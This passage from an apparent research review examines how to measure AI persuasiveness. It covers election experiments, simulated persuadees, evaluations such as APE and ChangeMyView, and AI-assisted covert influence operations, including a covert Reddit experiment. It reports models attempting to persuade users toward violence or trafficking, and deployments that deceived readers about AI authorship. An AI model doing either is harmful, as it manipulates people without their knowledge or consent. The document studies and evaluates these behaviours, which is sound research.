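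Even a small amount of this drift matters. Suppose a model moves both opponents and supporters 2.5 points towards its position, and everyone also drifts one point towards the middle. Opponents will appear to move 3.5 points and supporters 1.5, so opponents will look more than twice as persuadable.

Lin and colleagues accept this explanation for a slight fall in stated likelihood of voting among Polish participants who had started at 100%. But they attribute another shift to the model itself. When the pro-Nawrocki model was instructed not to use facts, Nawrocki's supporters moved 3.3 points towards his rival. Vague arguments may have put off some of his supporters, but without a control group, the researchers can't rule out the same drift.

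Regression to the mean is a poor explanation for the results on policy issues, because Hackenburg and colleagues generally measured effects against a control group whose answers would have shifted in the same way.

#### Room on the scale

Opponents also have further to go than supporters. If a model argues for the 100 end of the scale, one way to describe this is to suppose that it closes a fixed share, k, of the distance that remains:

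shift = k × (100 − first rating)

The table compares this rule (with k = 10%) to one in which everyone moves five points until they reach the end of the scale.

| First rating | Final rating if everyone moves by five points | Final rating if everyone closes 10% of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (opposed) | 15 | 19 |
| 50 (undecided) | 55 | 55 |
| 90 (aligned) | 95 | 91 |
| 98 (aligned) | 100 | 98.2 |

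The undecided person finishes at 55 under both rules. A study that compares only opponents with supporters could therefore provide little evidence about undecided people, whatever difference it finds between the two groups.

Lack of room on the rating scale can explain why supporters barely move, but not why opponents move at all or why the effects were so much larger in Canada than in the United States. Vargiu and Nai, as referees, suggested rerunning the analysis without people who already gave the model's candidate the highest possible rating. That would help, although it would still include people who rated the candidate 98 and had almost no room to go higher.

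#### New information

Opponents may move further because they have heard fewer good arguments for the other side. A Carney supporter has probably read plenty of reasons to vote for Carney and few to vote for Poilievre, so a model arguing for Poilievre can give her more new arguments than one arguing for Carney.

The best evidence that facts help models persuade comes from Canada and Poland, where Lin and colleagues instructed some models to persuade without facts or evidence. The gap between the two models' audiences fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland. In the British study of policy issues, telling models to supply information added 2.3 points to the effect of a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible, more than any other strategy did.

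A referee made a fair objection to the first of these results. The instruction also prohibited "rationality", "critical thinking" and "reason-based persuasion strategies", which the referee called "extremely lobotomizing". Those restrictions may have made the model's messages vague or confusing, so any loss of persuasive power could be due to that as well as to the missing facts. Lin and colleagues responded by publishing example messages, which read like ordinary campaign leaflets with the details removed. A cleaner test would keep the reasoning and remove only the facts that a participant hadn't heard before.

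Prior knowledge may also help explain the pattern across countries. Lin and colleagues suggest that further facts had little effect on Americans because they had already heard so much about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris. In the US experiment, the gap between the two models' audiences was 3.8 points after conversations about policy and about two points after conversations about the candidates' personal qualities. A model can more easily tell a voter something new about health policy than give them a new reason to trust a famous politician.

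Earlier research on conspiracy theories shows that facts can sway people with firm beliefs. In 2024, Costello and colleagues found that conversations with a model reduced belief in conspiracy theories even among apparently entrenched believers. Lin and colleagues describe those effects as similar in size to those they found in Canada and Poland, and cite later work in which Costello and colleagues attribute the effects to the facts and evidence in the conversations. Waldron describes another follow-up, published in PNAS Nexus, in which the arguments also worked on people who thought they were talking to a human expert.

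These results count against the theory that people reject any evidence that conflicts with their politics. They are less informative about ordinary political opinions, because a conspiracy theory makes factual claims that a model can often show to be false. Someone who opposes nuclear power because she doesn't want a power station near her home may already know all the relevant facts.

If new information is the main explanation, the effect on undecided people should depend on why they are undecided. Almost everything the model says will be new to someone who has ignored the campaign, whereas someone who has followed it closely and still can't choose has heard most of the arguments. Lin and colleagues did not compare these two groups, but they used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that searches for characteristics associated with larger or smaller effects. People who were more involved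 in politics consistently moved less, though the effect on them was still significant. People who trusted AI more moved further. Education, gender and race made no detectable difference. The analysis was exploratory, and political involvement is only a rough guide to who is undecided, since some uninvolved people always vote for the same party.

#### Politeness to the chatbot

Opponents might shift their answers a few points to be agreeable, whereas supporters already agree and can be polite without changing theirs. The researchers told American participants that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, which may have made opponents more willing to listen to it or more reluctant to dismiss it.

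Two results suggest that politeness isn't the whole explanation. The models that avoided facts were also instructed to be positive and respectful, yet they persuaded people much less. If participants were mainly rewarding good manners, removing the facts should have made little difference. The American models also changed participants' candidate preferences without detectably changing how warmly they felt towards the Democrats or the Republicans. Someone trying to please a pro-Harris chatbot could easily have rated the Democrats higher too.

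Carelessness doesn't explain the American result either. When Lin and colleagues excluded 65 participants who had failed an attention check, the gap between the two groups grew from 2.9 to 3.0 points. Participants wrote an average of about 32 words to the model in the first round, and their later messages were only slightly shorter.

Some people may have conceded the exact point they had just discussed out of politeness, because the model made a reasonable case, without changing their minds. None of these checks rules this out, and a fact-filled argument could make people feel more obliged to concede. The effects that remained after a month are better evidence that at least some of the change was real.

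The most plausible explanations for the results on policy issues are new information and the room participants had left to move on the response scale. Regression to the mean probably also contributes to the results of the election experiments, but nobody has measured how much.

### The evidence on undecided people

The table shows what each of the main experiments did with people who had no settled view.

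| Experiment | Groups in the reported results | Where undecided people went |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, US, Canadian and Polish candidates | Supporters of each of two candidates | Into one of the two camps |
| Lin and colleagues, Massachusetts ballot measure | Ratings below 20, from 20 to 80, and above 80 | Into a broad middle group |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 707 policy issues | Everyone, and people who initially disagreed | Into the overall average |
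| Longpré and colleagues, Debate.org | Voters who began with a tie, and voters who began opposed | Into their own group, but only if they later picked a side |

No published experiment, including those from 2026, seems to have compared how well a model persuades committed people and people recruited because they were undecided, while measuring both against a control group.

The Massachusetts experiment by Lin and colleagues comes closest to comparing committed people with those in the middle. It assigned committed participants either to a model that argued against their view on legalising psychedelics or to a control conversation. Strong opponents of the measure moved 14.8 points towards it, and strong supporters moved 5.6 points away from it. People in the middle talked to a model that argued for or against the measure, and the two groups finished 22.7 points apart. If both models were equally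 effective, each moved people about 11 points, which is about as far in scale points as the committed people moved.

Committed participants had more room to move on the scale than people in the middle. They all started more than 80 points from the end the model argued for. People in the middle started 50 points away on average, because the model argued in one direction for half of them and in the other direction for the rest. The middle group therefore moved about 23% of the available distance, compared with less than 19% for the strong opponents and less than 7% for the strong supporters. This is some evidence that people without an extreme view are easier to persuade than they appear from the raw figures.

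This evidence is also weak, partly because the middle group was so broad and had no control conversation. There were only 99 strong opponents, so the confidence interval for their shift runs from 6.0 to 23.7 points. An experiment with the same design, but with a narrower middle group and a control conversation for everyone, would answer the question much better.

In their experiment on the Polish election, Lin and colleagues asked participants how they would vote in the first round, with many candidates, and in a possible runoff between Trzaskowski and Nawrocki. The choice of model changed Trzaskowski's share by 9.5 percentage points in the first round and 11.4 in the runoff. It changed Nawrocki's share by 6.3 points in the first round and 13.3 in the runoff.

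The same people answered both questions after the same conversation, so the larger runoff effects can't be due to a more persuadable sample or a better argument. The most likely reason is that many participants had a favourite who would not be in the runoff. A model might fail to persuade those people to abandon their first choice but still affect which of the remaining two they preferred. They would have counted as committed on a screening question about the first round but might have counted as undecided on one about the runoff.

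## Using AI models and online forums in place of recruited participants

Finding enough undecided people can mean screening thousands of volunteers, which is slow and expensive, so many developers test persuasion without recruiting an audience. They may have a second language model play the person being persuaded, ask a model or a human judge to score the persuasive text, or compare a model's arguments with those people have posted on a forum. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) could run an evaluation on 600 topics in about ten minutes.

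Substitutes also avoid the risk of harming participants. A researcher can't ethically try to talk volunteers into joining a terrorist group. Kowal and colleagues note that a covert experiment on a debate forum raised severe ethical concerns even though its topics were much milder.

### A model as the person being persuaded

Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), in *Persuade Me if You Can*, had language models try to persuade each other. They told the persuader model to win complete support for a claim regardless of its own view, and the persuadee model to be sensible and consider the arguments.

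The persuadee first states its opinion and rates its support from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support). The two models then take turns, and with each message the persuadee gives a new rating that the persuader doesn't see. The persuader makes one argument in the short version and up to four in the long one. The exchange stops early if the persuadee's rating reaches 5. Finally, the persuadee gives its decision in response to a prompt that restates the claim. To keep the comparison fair, every persuader starts from the same opening message and rating for a given persuadee.

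The claims included 961 matters of opinion, such as whether shops should sell lab-grown meat, and 817 false answers to factual questions. Bozdag and colleagues scored each conversation by how much of the available distance the persuadee moved:

score if support rises = (final rating − first rating) / (5 − first rating)

score if support falls = (final rating − first rating) / (first rating − 1)

| Persuadee | First rating | Final rating | Score |
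|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed | 2 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Neutral | 3 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Aligned | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |

A one-step move by an aligned persuadee therefore counts three times as much as one by an opposed persuadee. This weighting is reasonable for comparing persuaders that face the same persuadees, but it would make an aligned audience look unusually easy to persuade.

Larger models were generally more persuasive. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o performed about equally well and beat Claude 3 Haiku by 30%. Longer conversations had larger effects, but most of the effect came from the first two arguments. GPT-4o was over 50% more resistant to false answers than Llama 3.3 70B, but it changed its position more readily on matters of opinion. In later runs, o4-mini was both the most persuasive model and the hardest to persuade. Developers have since replaced all of these models, but the procedure works with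 newer ones.

To check the persuadees' ratings, Bozdag and colleagues asked 12 graduate students to read 125 conversations and judge the persuadee's position from its messages. The students' judgments of whether the model supported, opposed or was neutral about the claim matched its own rating 76% of the time. This shows that the ratings usually fit what the model wrote, but not that a person would have reacted to the arguments the same way.

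The final question catches some false successes. In one conversation, Claude 3 Haiku had to argue that a watched pot never boils. It conceded that the claim was wrong and suggested instead that waiting makes the time feel longer. The persuadee agreed with this new claim, and its rating rose to 5. When the final question restated the original claim, the rating fell to 1.

The procedure has no control conversation, although some ratings may change without any persuasion. When Bozdag and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT-4o for its opinions on the same claims, its answers hardly varied. Yet its most common answer matched its initial rating in the persuasion test only 66% of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was 16%. An evaluator could easily measure these changes by having each persuadee also hold a conversation on an unrelated subject.

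Claude 3 Opus ranked first, Claude 3 Haiku second and Claude 2 last, the same order as in Anthropic's earlier study with human participants. This match is the best evidence that the results carry over to people, but three models can be ranked in only six ways, so it would happen by chance one time in six.

### Scoring the text

A simpler method is to show a model two arguments and ask which is more persuasive. Bozdag and colleagues tried this with pairs of arguments from Anthropic's study, which had measured how much each argument changed people's ratings. GPT-4o picked the argument that changed ratings more 54.6% of the time, and Llama 3 70B did so 49.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using only pairs with a large difference raised GPT-4o's accuracy to just 55.4%. A model that Bozdag and colleagues trained specifically for the task scored 47.2%.

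Human judges can provide better training data, but they may still be judging style. In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) had people compare short texts with versions that a model had rewritten to sound more or less persuasive, then trained a scoring model on these comparisons. The scoring model can detect persuasive language that nobody asked for. For example, Llama 3's language became substantially more or less persuasive depending on the persona in its instructions, even when the task was only to paraphrase.

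A single score for each text also can't show that an argument persuades undecided people but not committed ones. To measure that difference, a judge would have to score the text separately for each audience, and someone would have to check those scores against real people's responses.

### ChangeMyView and MakeMePay

ChangeMyView is a forum on Reddit where people post an opinion, give their reasons and invite others to argue against it. A poster who changes their mind awards the successful reply a "delta". Researchers like the forum because it records a person's starting view, the arguments against it and the person's own report of whether they changed their mind.

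The posters hold a view and defend it, so they aren't undecided, but they have also asked to hear the other side, which most committed people never do. Some may already have doubts, and others may enjoy a debate. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, add that the forum's users are probably younger and more politically engaged than the general public. Posters can also award a delta when they concede only part of their view, so a delta doesn't necessarily mean that they switched sides.

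In OpenAI's ChangeMyView test, its models replied to posts from the forum, and human evaluators rated how persuasive these replies and forum users' replies were. The test didn't measure whether the posters changed their minds. OpenAI used the ratings to calculate the probability that a random AI reply would be rated more persuasive than a random human one. In the system card (a safety report) for its o1 model, OpenAI reported a probability of roughly 80% to 90% for o1 and GPT-4o, and treated anything above 95% as clearly superhuman.

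This does not mean that the models changed 80% to 90% of minds. A random forum reply is also a fairly low bar, and OpenAI concluded that o1 did not outperform top human writers. It rated o1's persuasion risk "medium", the highest rating that allowed release under its rules at the time (OpenAI, 2024).

In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, one model tries to get another to donate money. In a companion test, MakeMeSay, one model tries to make another say a particular word. Kowal and colleagues criticise simulated tests like these for using narrow, artificial situations. The model playing the donor in MakeMePay also has no money to lose, unlike the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment.

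Both tests date from when OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, from January 2025, still included two persuasion evaluations with human raters. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, so neither test can now delay a model's release under it, though OpenAI may still use both for research.

### Testing whether a model will try

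Kowal and colleagues' Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE) measures whether a model tries to persuade, not whether it succeeds. They count a message as an attempt if it appears intended to shape someone's beliefs or actions. Even an unpersuasive model could be dangerous if it promoted violence to millions of people, because some of them might be receptive.

APE's 600 topics range from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and serious crimes. GPT-4o plays a user whose initial belief in the statement is between 0 and 20 out of 100, and the tested model has three rounds to argue for it. A second model identifies refusals, and a third decides whether each remaining message is an attempt to persuade. On a sample of messages, this third model agreed with the majority verdict of three researchers 84% of the time.

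All the models tried to persuade the user on harmless topics. On the most harmful ones, such as violence and human trafficking, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried in about 30% of cases, while o3 and o4-mini nearly always refused. GPT-4o tried on 59 of 100 topics, although it refused every time Kowal and colleagues asked it directly to help with the same acts. A model can therefore refuse to help with a crime and still encourage someone else to commit it. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't describe current safeguards.

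The task suits an automated judge because the answer is yes or no. When Kowal and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate the strength of each attempt instead, its accuracy fell from 86% on the coarsest scale to 2% on a 100-level scale.

The simulated user can still affect the result. Replacing GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Pro in that role raised GPT-4o's attempt rate on the most harmful topics from 64% to 71%. Because the user always starts out opposed, the published results don't show how models respond to undecided users. A model might be more likely to argue for something harmful when the user hasn't objected to it. The published code allows other starting beliefs, so an evaluator could test this by setting the user's initial belief to 50.

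### How well simulated people match real ones

Chen and colleagues compared eight models' judgements with what ChangeMyView posters had done. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. Each model played the poster, read one reply at a time, and judged whether the reply had changed its view.

The models were right between 54% and 59% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.5 did best. Chen and colleagues report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match:

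kappa = (0.589 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.178

The task is hard, and people might not be much better at guessing what persuaded a stranger. Some of the unsuccessful replies may also have persuaded the poster later in the discussion. But a small change in the instructions had a large effect on the models. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the poster, it accepted about 80% of the replies. When it predicted the poster's reaction as an outside observer, it predicted that the poster would accept about 20%. The true figure was 50% by design.

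The models also preferred replies that stayed close to the original post, whereas posters were more likely to award a delta to replies that introduced new material. This difference matters because new information is one of the most likely reasons that people move towards a position they oppose. Using several models wouldn't necessarily fix the problem, since the models agreed with one another much more than with people.

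Moore and colleagues tested three simulated persuadees in whole conversations. Two were ordinary language models told at the start what to believe. The third used the project's Bayesian network, updating it after every message. Each faced GPT-5 and a deliberately useless persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the statement.

In the two ordinary simulations, beliefs moved about 8 and 10 points further on a 100-point scale in response to the useless persuader, which only repeated itself, than in response to GPT-5. One simulated person started with a belief of about 3 out of 100 that governments should have the right to censor the internet. GPT-5's arguments left that belief almost unchanged, but repetition moved it to 92. In the Bayesian version, beliefs moved about 7 points less in response to repetition than in response to GPT-5.

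The choice of simulation also changed which persuader appeared best. Moore and colleagues ranked five leading models and the useless persuader against each simulation. The useless persuader came second against one ordinary simulation, first against the other and last against the Bayesian version. At most one of these rankings can be right for people, but the project's human participants talked only to GPT-5, so their data can't show which, if any, is right.

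There is less evidence about the size of the effects. In a pilot with 76 people and one statement, Moore and colleagues tested how closely each simulation reproduced the beliefs of a real person with similar starting views. The average error was between 14 and 15 points for all three simulations, and about 15 when they used another real person as the prediction. The simulations did about as well as using another person, but this doesn't show that any of them would give the right average effect for a new model or subject. When GPT-5.4, rather than a person, judged the conversations, the Bayesian version also seemed as human as real participants.

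### Simulating undecided and committed voters

Telling a model to start at 50 doesn't make it behave like an undecided voter. A rating of 50 is as ambiguous for a simulated voter as for a real one. Someone who knows little about the election is especially hard to simulate, because the model may have been trained on facts that would be news to that person. Using the model's own opinions doesn't solve the problem either. Bozdag and colleagues found that most models' ratings averaged near neutral, but individual ratings clustered on "oppose" and "support".

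Simulating committed voters presents the opposite problem, because a model told to hold a firm view may abandon it. Moore and colleagues started one ordinary simulation at 1 out of 100 in its belief that people convicted of serious crimes should regain the right to vote. After GPT-5 argued for the idea, the belief rose to 93. When they started the same simulation at 99 and GPT-5 argued against the idea, the belief stayed at 99. Earlier research they cite found that models are sometimes easier to persuade towards liberal positions than away from them. A simulated election could therefore show many conservatives switching and liberals holding firm because of the model's own leanings, regardless of what real voters would do.

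Researchers can't yet correct these errors, because they lack a controlled comparison of undecided and committed people for a simulation to match.

### When a substitute is good enough

Substitutes work best when the question is about the persuader's behaviour. APE can show that a model is willing to promote violence, but not whether anyone would be persuaded. Simulated conversations can also reveal practical faults, such as a persuader that abandons its assigned claim, before a developer pays participants. If the concern is that one AI agent might persuade another to ignore a safety rule, the second model is the actual audience rather than a substitute.

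Simulated participants are a risky way to choose which models or prompts to test on people. A developer using Moore and colleagues' ordinary simulations would have shortlisted the persuader that only repeated itself. Developers who need a shortlist should also include a random selection of the rejected versions in the human test, to see whether the simulation discarded something effective. Before relying on a simulated ranking, they should check it against results from people, with undecided and committed participants reported separately. Ranking five models is a much stronger check than ranking three, because the chance of a random order matching the human one is 1 in 120 rather than 1 in 6.

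On current evidence, no substitute for recruited participants can measure how many scale points or votes a model would shift, or show whether undecided people are easier to persuade than committed ones. A low score from a simulated audience is also a poor reason to declare a model safe, because the model playing the audience can accept 80% of arguments or 20% depending on how the evaluator words its role.

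## How laboratory tests differ from real influence operations

Unlike a laboratory experiment, an influence operation doesn't recruit participants, pay them or ask for their consent. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert operations as deceptive attempts to sway public opinion or political outcomes by people who conceal their identity or intentions. Experiments show that a model can change people's minds when they talk to it, but an operation's targets may never receive its message, scroll past it or already agree with it.

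### Conditions that raise or lower the effect

Experiments pay participants to concentrate, so they overstate the effect a message would have in ordinary life. In the British study of 19 models, participants spent an average of nine minutes in conversation. Someone reading a comment under a video may be distracted by the video, the other comments or whatever else they are doing, and may not finish it.

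The need to opt in also makes laboratory effects look too large. One of Nature's referees for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* objected that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be more open to new arguments than other voters, especially if they are already on a survey site and expect to complete a task. Lin and colleagues accepted the point and added to their discussion that getting voters to talk to a campaign's chatbot would be "a major challenge", particularly supporters of the other side, who had shown the largest effects.

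Participants also know they are talking to a persuasive AI, and it is harder to say which way this skews the result. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) gives it as a reason to doubt that the findings on elections would carry over to real politics. A warning could make people argue back, in which case laboratory tests understate what a hidden operation could achieve. But another referee suggested that people may see an AI as more objective than a human, and an operation that uses fake human accounts would lose that advantage. Being labelled as AI is not essential to a model's persuasiveness, since models beat the debaters and canvassers without the label.

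A single laboratory session probably understates the effect of a long campaign. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes the "illusory truth effect", in which people are more likely to believe a claim after seeing it repeatedly. Older campaigns exploited this by posting one message word for word from many accounts. A model can reword the message for each account, which makes the repetition harder to notice. But a month of short posts isn't equivalent to a month of conversations, so an evaluator can't estimate a campaign's effect by multiplying the laboratory effect by the number of contacts.

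Differences in trust can make laboratory tests overstate or understate an operation's influence. Participants in a university survey have some reason to think that the researchers won't lie to them. An anonymous account has no such reputation, so the laboratory test overstates what such an account could do. In 2024, other users quickly identified comments by a Russian operation called Doppelganger as coming from "Russian bots", according to SC Magazine's *OpenAI report reveals threat actors using ChatGPT in influence operations*. Some operations instead borrow credibility from an organization. The Russian accounts that OpenAI described in August 2026 promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. If readers trust such an organization more than they trust a chatbot in a survey, the test could understate the organization's influence.

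Most experiments present the model's arguments without any opposing ones, which overstates the effect in a contested election. The referee who raised the opt-in problem doubted that a shift of two or three scale points would matter where voters hear many competing messages. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) found in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* that, in the last month of the 2016 US presidential campaign, the average participant's Twitter feed had about four posts a day from Russian accounts, 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. An evaluator could estimate the effect of competition by having a random half of the participants read a rebuttal before giving their final rating.

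### Whom operations reach

Researchers choose their participants, but an influence operation is limited to the people its accounts reach. The Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, ran accounts that posed as Americans, and in 2016 these reached a narrow audience. Eady and colleagues surveyed 1,496 US Twitter users up to three times between April and October, and collected posts from the eight months before the election by everyone those users followed.

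About 15 people, or 1% of the sample, received 70% of the Russian posts, and 10% of the sample received 98%. People who called themselves strong Republicans had roughly nine times as many of these posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. Few people followed the Russian accounts directly, and most of the posts reached their feeds because ordinary users had shared them.

A laboratory test of undecided people would therefore have measured the effect on an audience that this operation largely did not reach. It would probably also have overstated the number of votes the operation could change, because most strong Republicans already favoured Donald Trump.

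Eady and colleagues also checked whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds changed their views more between surveys. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the posts and changes in opinions on eight policy issues, in how far apart people thought the candidates were, or in votes. Their estimate for the vote is a loss of 0.18 percentage points for Trump, with a 90% interval from a loss of 1.15 to a gain of 0.78. The top of that interval is about as large as Trump's winning margin in Wisconsin (0.77 points). But the estimate covers only Twitter users, and Hillary Clinton would have needed other states as well to win.

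Nobody assigned the posts at random, so these comparisons can't establish cause and effect. The data show which posts were in a feed but not which ones the user read. They also leave out Facebook, images and videos, and the hacking of Democratic emails. The most important limit for this subject is that the estimates mainly describe heavily exposed Republicans. Eady and colleagues warn that the results could have been different if the posts had reached other people. The study provides good evidence that the operation missed most persuadable voters, but little evidence of how those voters would have reacted.

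### Aims other than conversion

Many influence operations don't try to convert anyone, so an operation can fail every persuasion test and still achieve its aim. Eady and colleagues describe three strategies the Russian campaign could have followed: persuading moderates, getting Trump's supporters to vote, and keeping Clinton's supporters at home. Researchers and government investigators generally agree that the campaign also encouraged disaffected liberals, many of whom had backed Bernie Sanders, to vote for a third party or abstain.

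Other operations try to make a view look popular. KIOS's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes "Sneer Review", a Chinese operation that used ChatGPT to write posts and then the replies to them. It generated critical comments about a Taiwanese game in which players fight the Chinese Communist Party, then a long article claiming that the game had faced widespread backlash. It also produced both praise and criticism of the closure of the US Agency for International Development, a mix that seems unlikely to convert people to either side.

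Some influence operations don't need the public to believe them. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generative propaganda* that content meant only to "flood" a conversation doesn't have to be credible. MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026) reports on operations that aimed to silence critics of the Chinese government, partly by using thousands of fake accounts to report dissidents' accounts to the platforms. This tactic only has to fool the platforms' moderators.

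Each aim needs its own outcome and often its own participants.

| Aim | What to measure | Whom to test |
|---|---|---|
| Convert people | Vote choice | Undecided people and opponents |
| Rally supporters | Intention to vote, signatures, donations | Supporters |
| Discourage voting | Intention to vote, then turnout records | The other side's supporters |
| Create an impression of consensus | Estimates of how many people hold the view, and willingness to disagree in public | A broad sample |
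| Flood a conversation | Whether people can still find and recall accurate information | People looking for information on the subject |
| Sow distrust | Trust in election results and belief in accurate news | A broad sample |
| Silence critics | How many critics keep posting | The critics |

Suppose a player rates the Taiwanese game at 70 both before and after reading 30 hostile comments. An attitude scale shows no effect. But if her estimate of the share of players who dislike the game has risen from 20% to 60%, the operation has achieved its aim, and she may keep her opinion to herself.

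An evaluator measuring distrust should test belief in true reports as well as false ones. An operation that makes people doubt everything would lower belief in both, and a test with only false reports would record this as an improvement. News about an operation can also cause distrust. Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. Measuring that effect would require a group that reads about the operation but never sees its posts.

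### How operations use AI, and what it wins them

OpenAI regularly reports on influence operations it finds among ChatGPT's users. The first report, in May 2024, covered five operations and rated none above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which measures an operation's impact from 1 to 6. The operations mostly used OpenAI's models to write posts, fake engagement, translate text and debug code.

Two years later, operations were doing similar work, often still with poor results. HNGN's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to inflame U.S. tech debates, OpenAI says* (2026) describes one operation that produced comments and comic strips blaming AI data centres for high electricity bills, and another that produced cartoons attacking US tariffs. Both joined arguments that Americans were already having, and OpenAI saw little or no real-world effect. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026),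 users also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins on several platforms and for help with their work reports. They invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States.

In real influence operations, distribution seems to matter more than the writing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) reports that AI-generated content did not appear to be the decisive factor in engagement, and that the popularity of the accounts that posted it was probably a main driver. A laboratory test can't detect the advantage of a popular account because the researcher delivers every message to every participant in the treatment group.

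In October 2026, OpenAI reported two operations with a much wider reach. It rated a Russian operation at 5, the first it had rated at that level, and an Iranian one at 4, according to Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* (2026). Both had got material into established media.

The Russian operators claimed to have impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that a Peruvian outlet covered one such event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

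CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the operation also ran a fake think-tank whose Latin American staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors and, to a lesser extent, to generate fake material. They also relied on fooling schools and on the work of journalists. The high rating is therefore not evidence that a model had become more persuasive.

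The Iranian operation used AI more directly, polishing articles with it and pitching them to editors under seven invented bylines. About a dozen outlets published or syndicated almost 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators also generated batches of political comments, but OpenAI found little evidence of substantial engagement with them, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. If this pattern is common, a realistic test of such an operation would measure whether editors accept the articles as well as whether readers believe them.

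These reports are better evidence of the operations' methods than of their persuasiveness. A politician's reaction shows that a story spread, not that it changed anyone's mind. OpenAI also can't see operations that use other companies' models or run an open model on their own computers. The operators' own figures are not reliable evidence either. Business Today says that their internal reports used misleading calculations to inflate their success, and the Russian operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for.

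### A propaganda site that adopted AI

Wack and colleagues studied DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. The site copied stories almost word for word from a few partisan sites until 20 September 2023, when it began rewriting stories with OpenAI's GPT-3. The researchers could date the change because some articles still contained notes from the model, including a note that the text favoured Republicans and Trump.

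Wack and colleagues compared 22,889 articles from the operation's site, covering April to November. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, even though the comparison excluded a period of low output just before the change. The site also drew on more sources and covered a wider range of subjects. They caution that something else in the operation may have changed at the same time.

They showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the change and ten published after it. Both sets substantially raised agreement with the articles' main claims. The older articles raised it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. An earlier paper, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), similarly found that articles written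 by GPT-3 could be as persuasive as real propaganda under certain conditions.

The counts of articles come from a real operation, but the evidence on persuasion comes from another paid survey. The survey doesn't show how many people read DC Weekly or whether any of them changed their minds. Wack and colleagues think the rewritten articles probably served mainly to make the site look genuine, so that readers would believe a small number of invented stories. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of Congress, repeated one of these stories, which claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Testing whether a typical AI-written article persuades readers would not have measured how much the rewritten articles helped make such stories believable.

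### The University of Zurich's covert experiment

Researchers from the University of Zurich avoided several of the laboratory's artificial conditions by experimenting on people who didn't know they were being studied. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used AI-powered accounts to answer 1,061 posts on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView and counted the deltas their replies earned, which users award to comments that change their view.

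*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's extended abstract, describes the method. Software randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post. Personalised replies also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from their posting history. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The system drafted 16 replies, another model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner, typically after about 15 minutes.

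| Replies | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Trained on successful comments | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human comments (not randomised) | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The random assignment supports comparisons between the three AI versions. Personalisation made no clear difference, much as in the laboratory. The comparison with humans is weaker because people choose which posts to answer and, unlike the AI, don't write 16 drafts and submit the best one. The experiment also had no control group of posts that the AI didn't answer.

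Missing data are a bigger problem. The team discarded every post that was later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061. If the three groups were about the same size, the AI earned deltas on roughly 70 of those 478 posts. If none of the discarded posts had produced a delta, the overall rate would fall from about 15% to 6.6% (70 / 1,061). That is still about twice the human figure, but not up to six times.

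The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7%. This isn't directly comparable with the team's figures, which count only posts that survived, not every comment. Forum users had also asked to hear opposing arguments, so the experiment didn't show how to reach people who would rather not listen. It does suggest that secrecy is feasible, since the team says no user raised the possibility that AI had written the comments.

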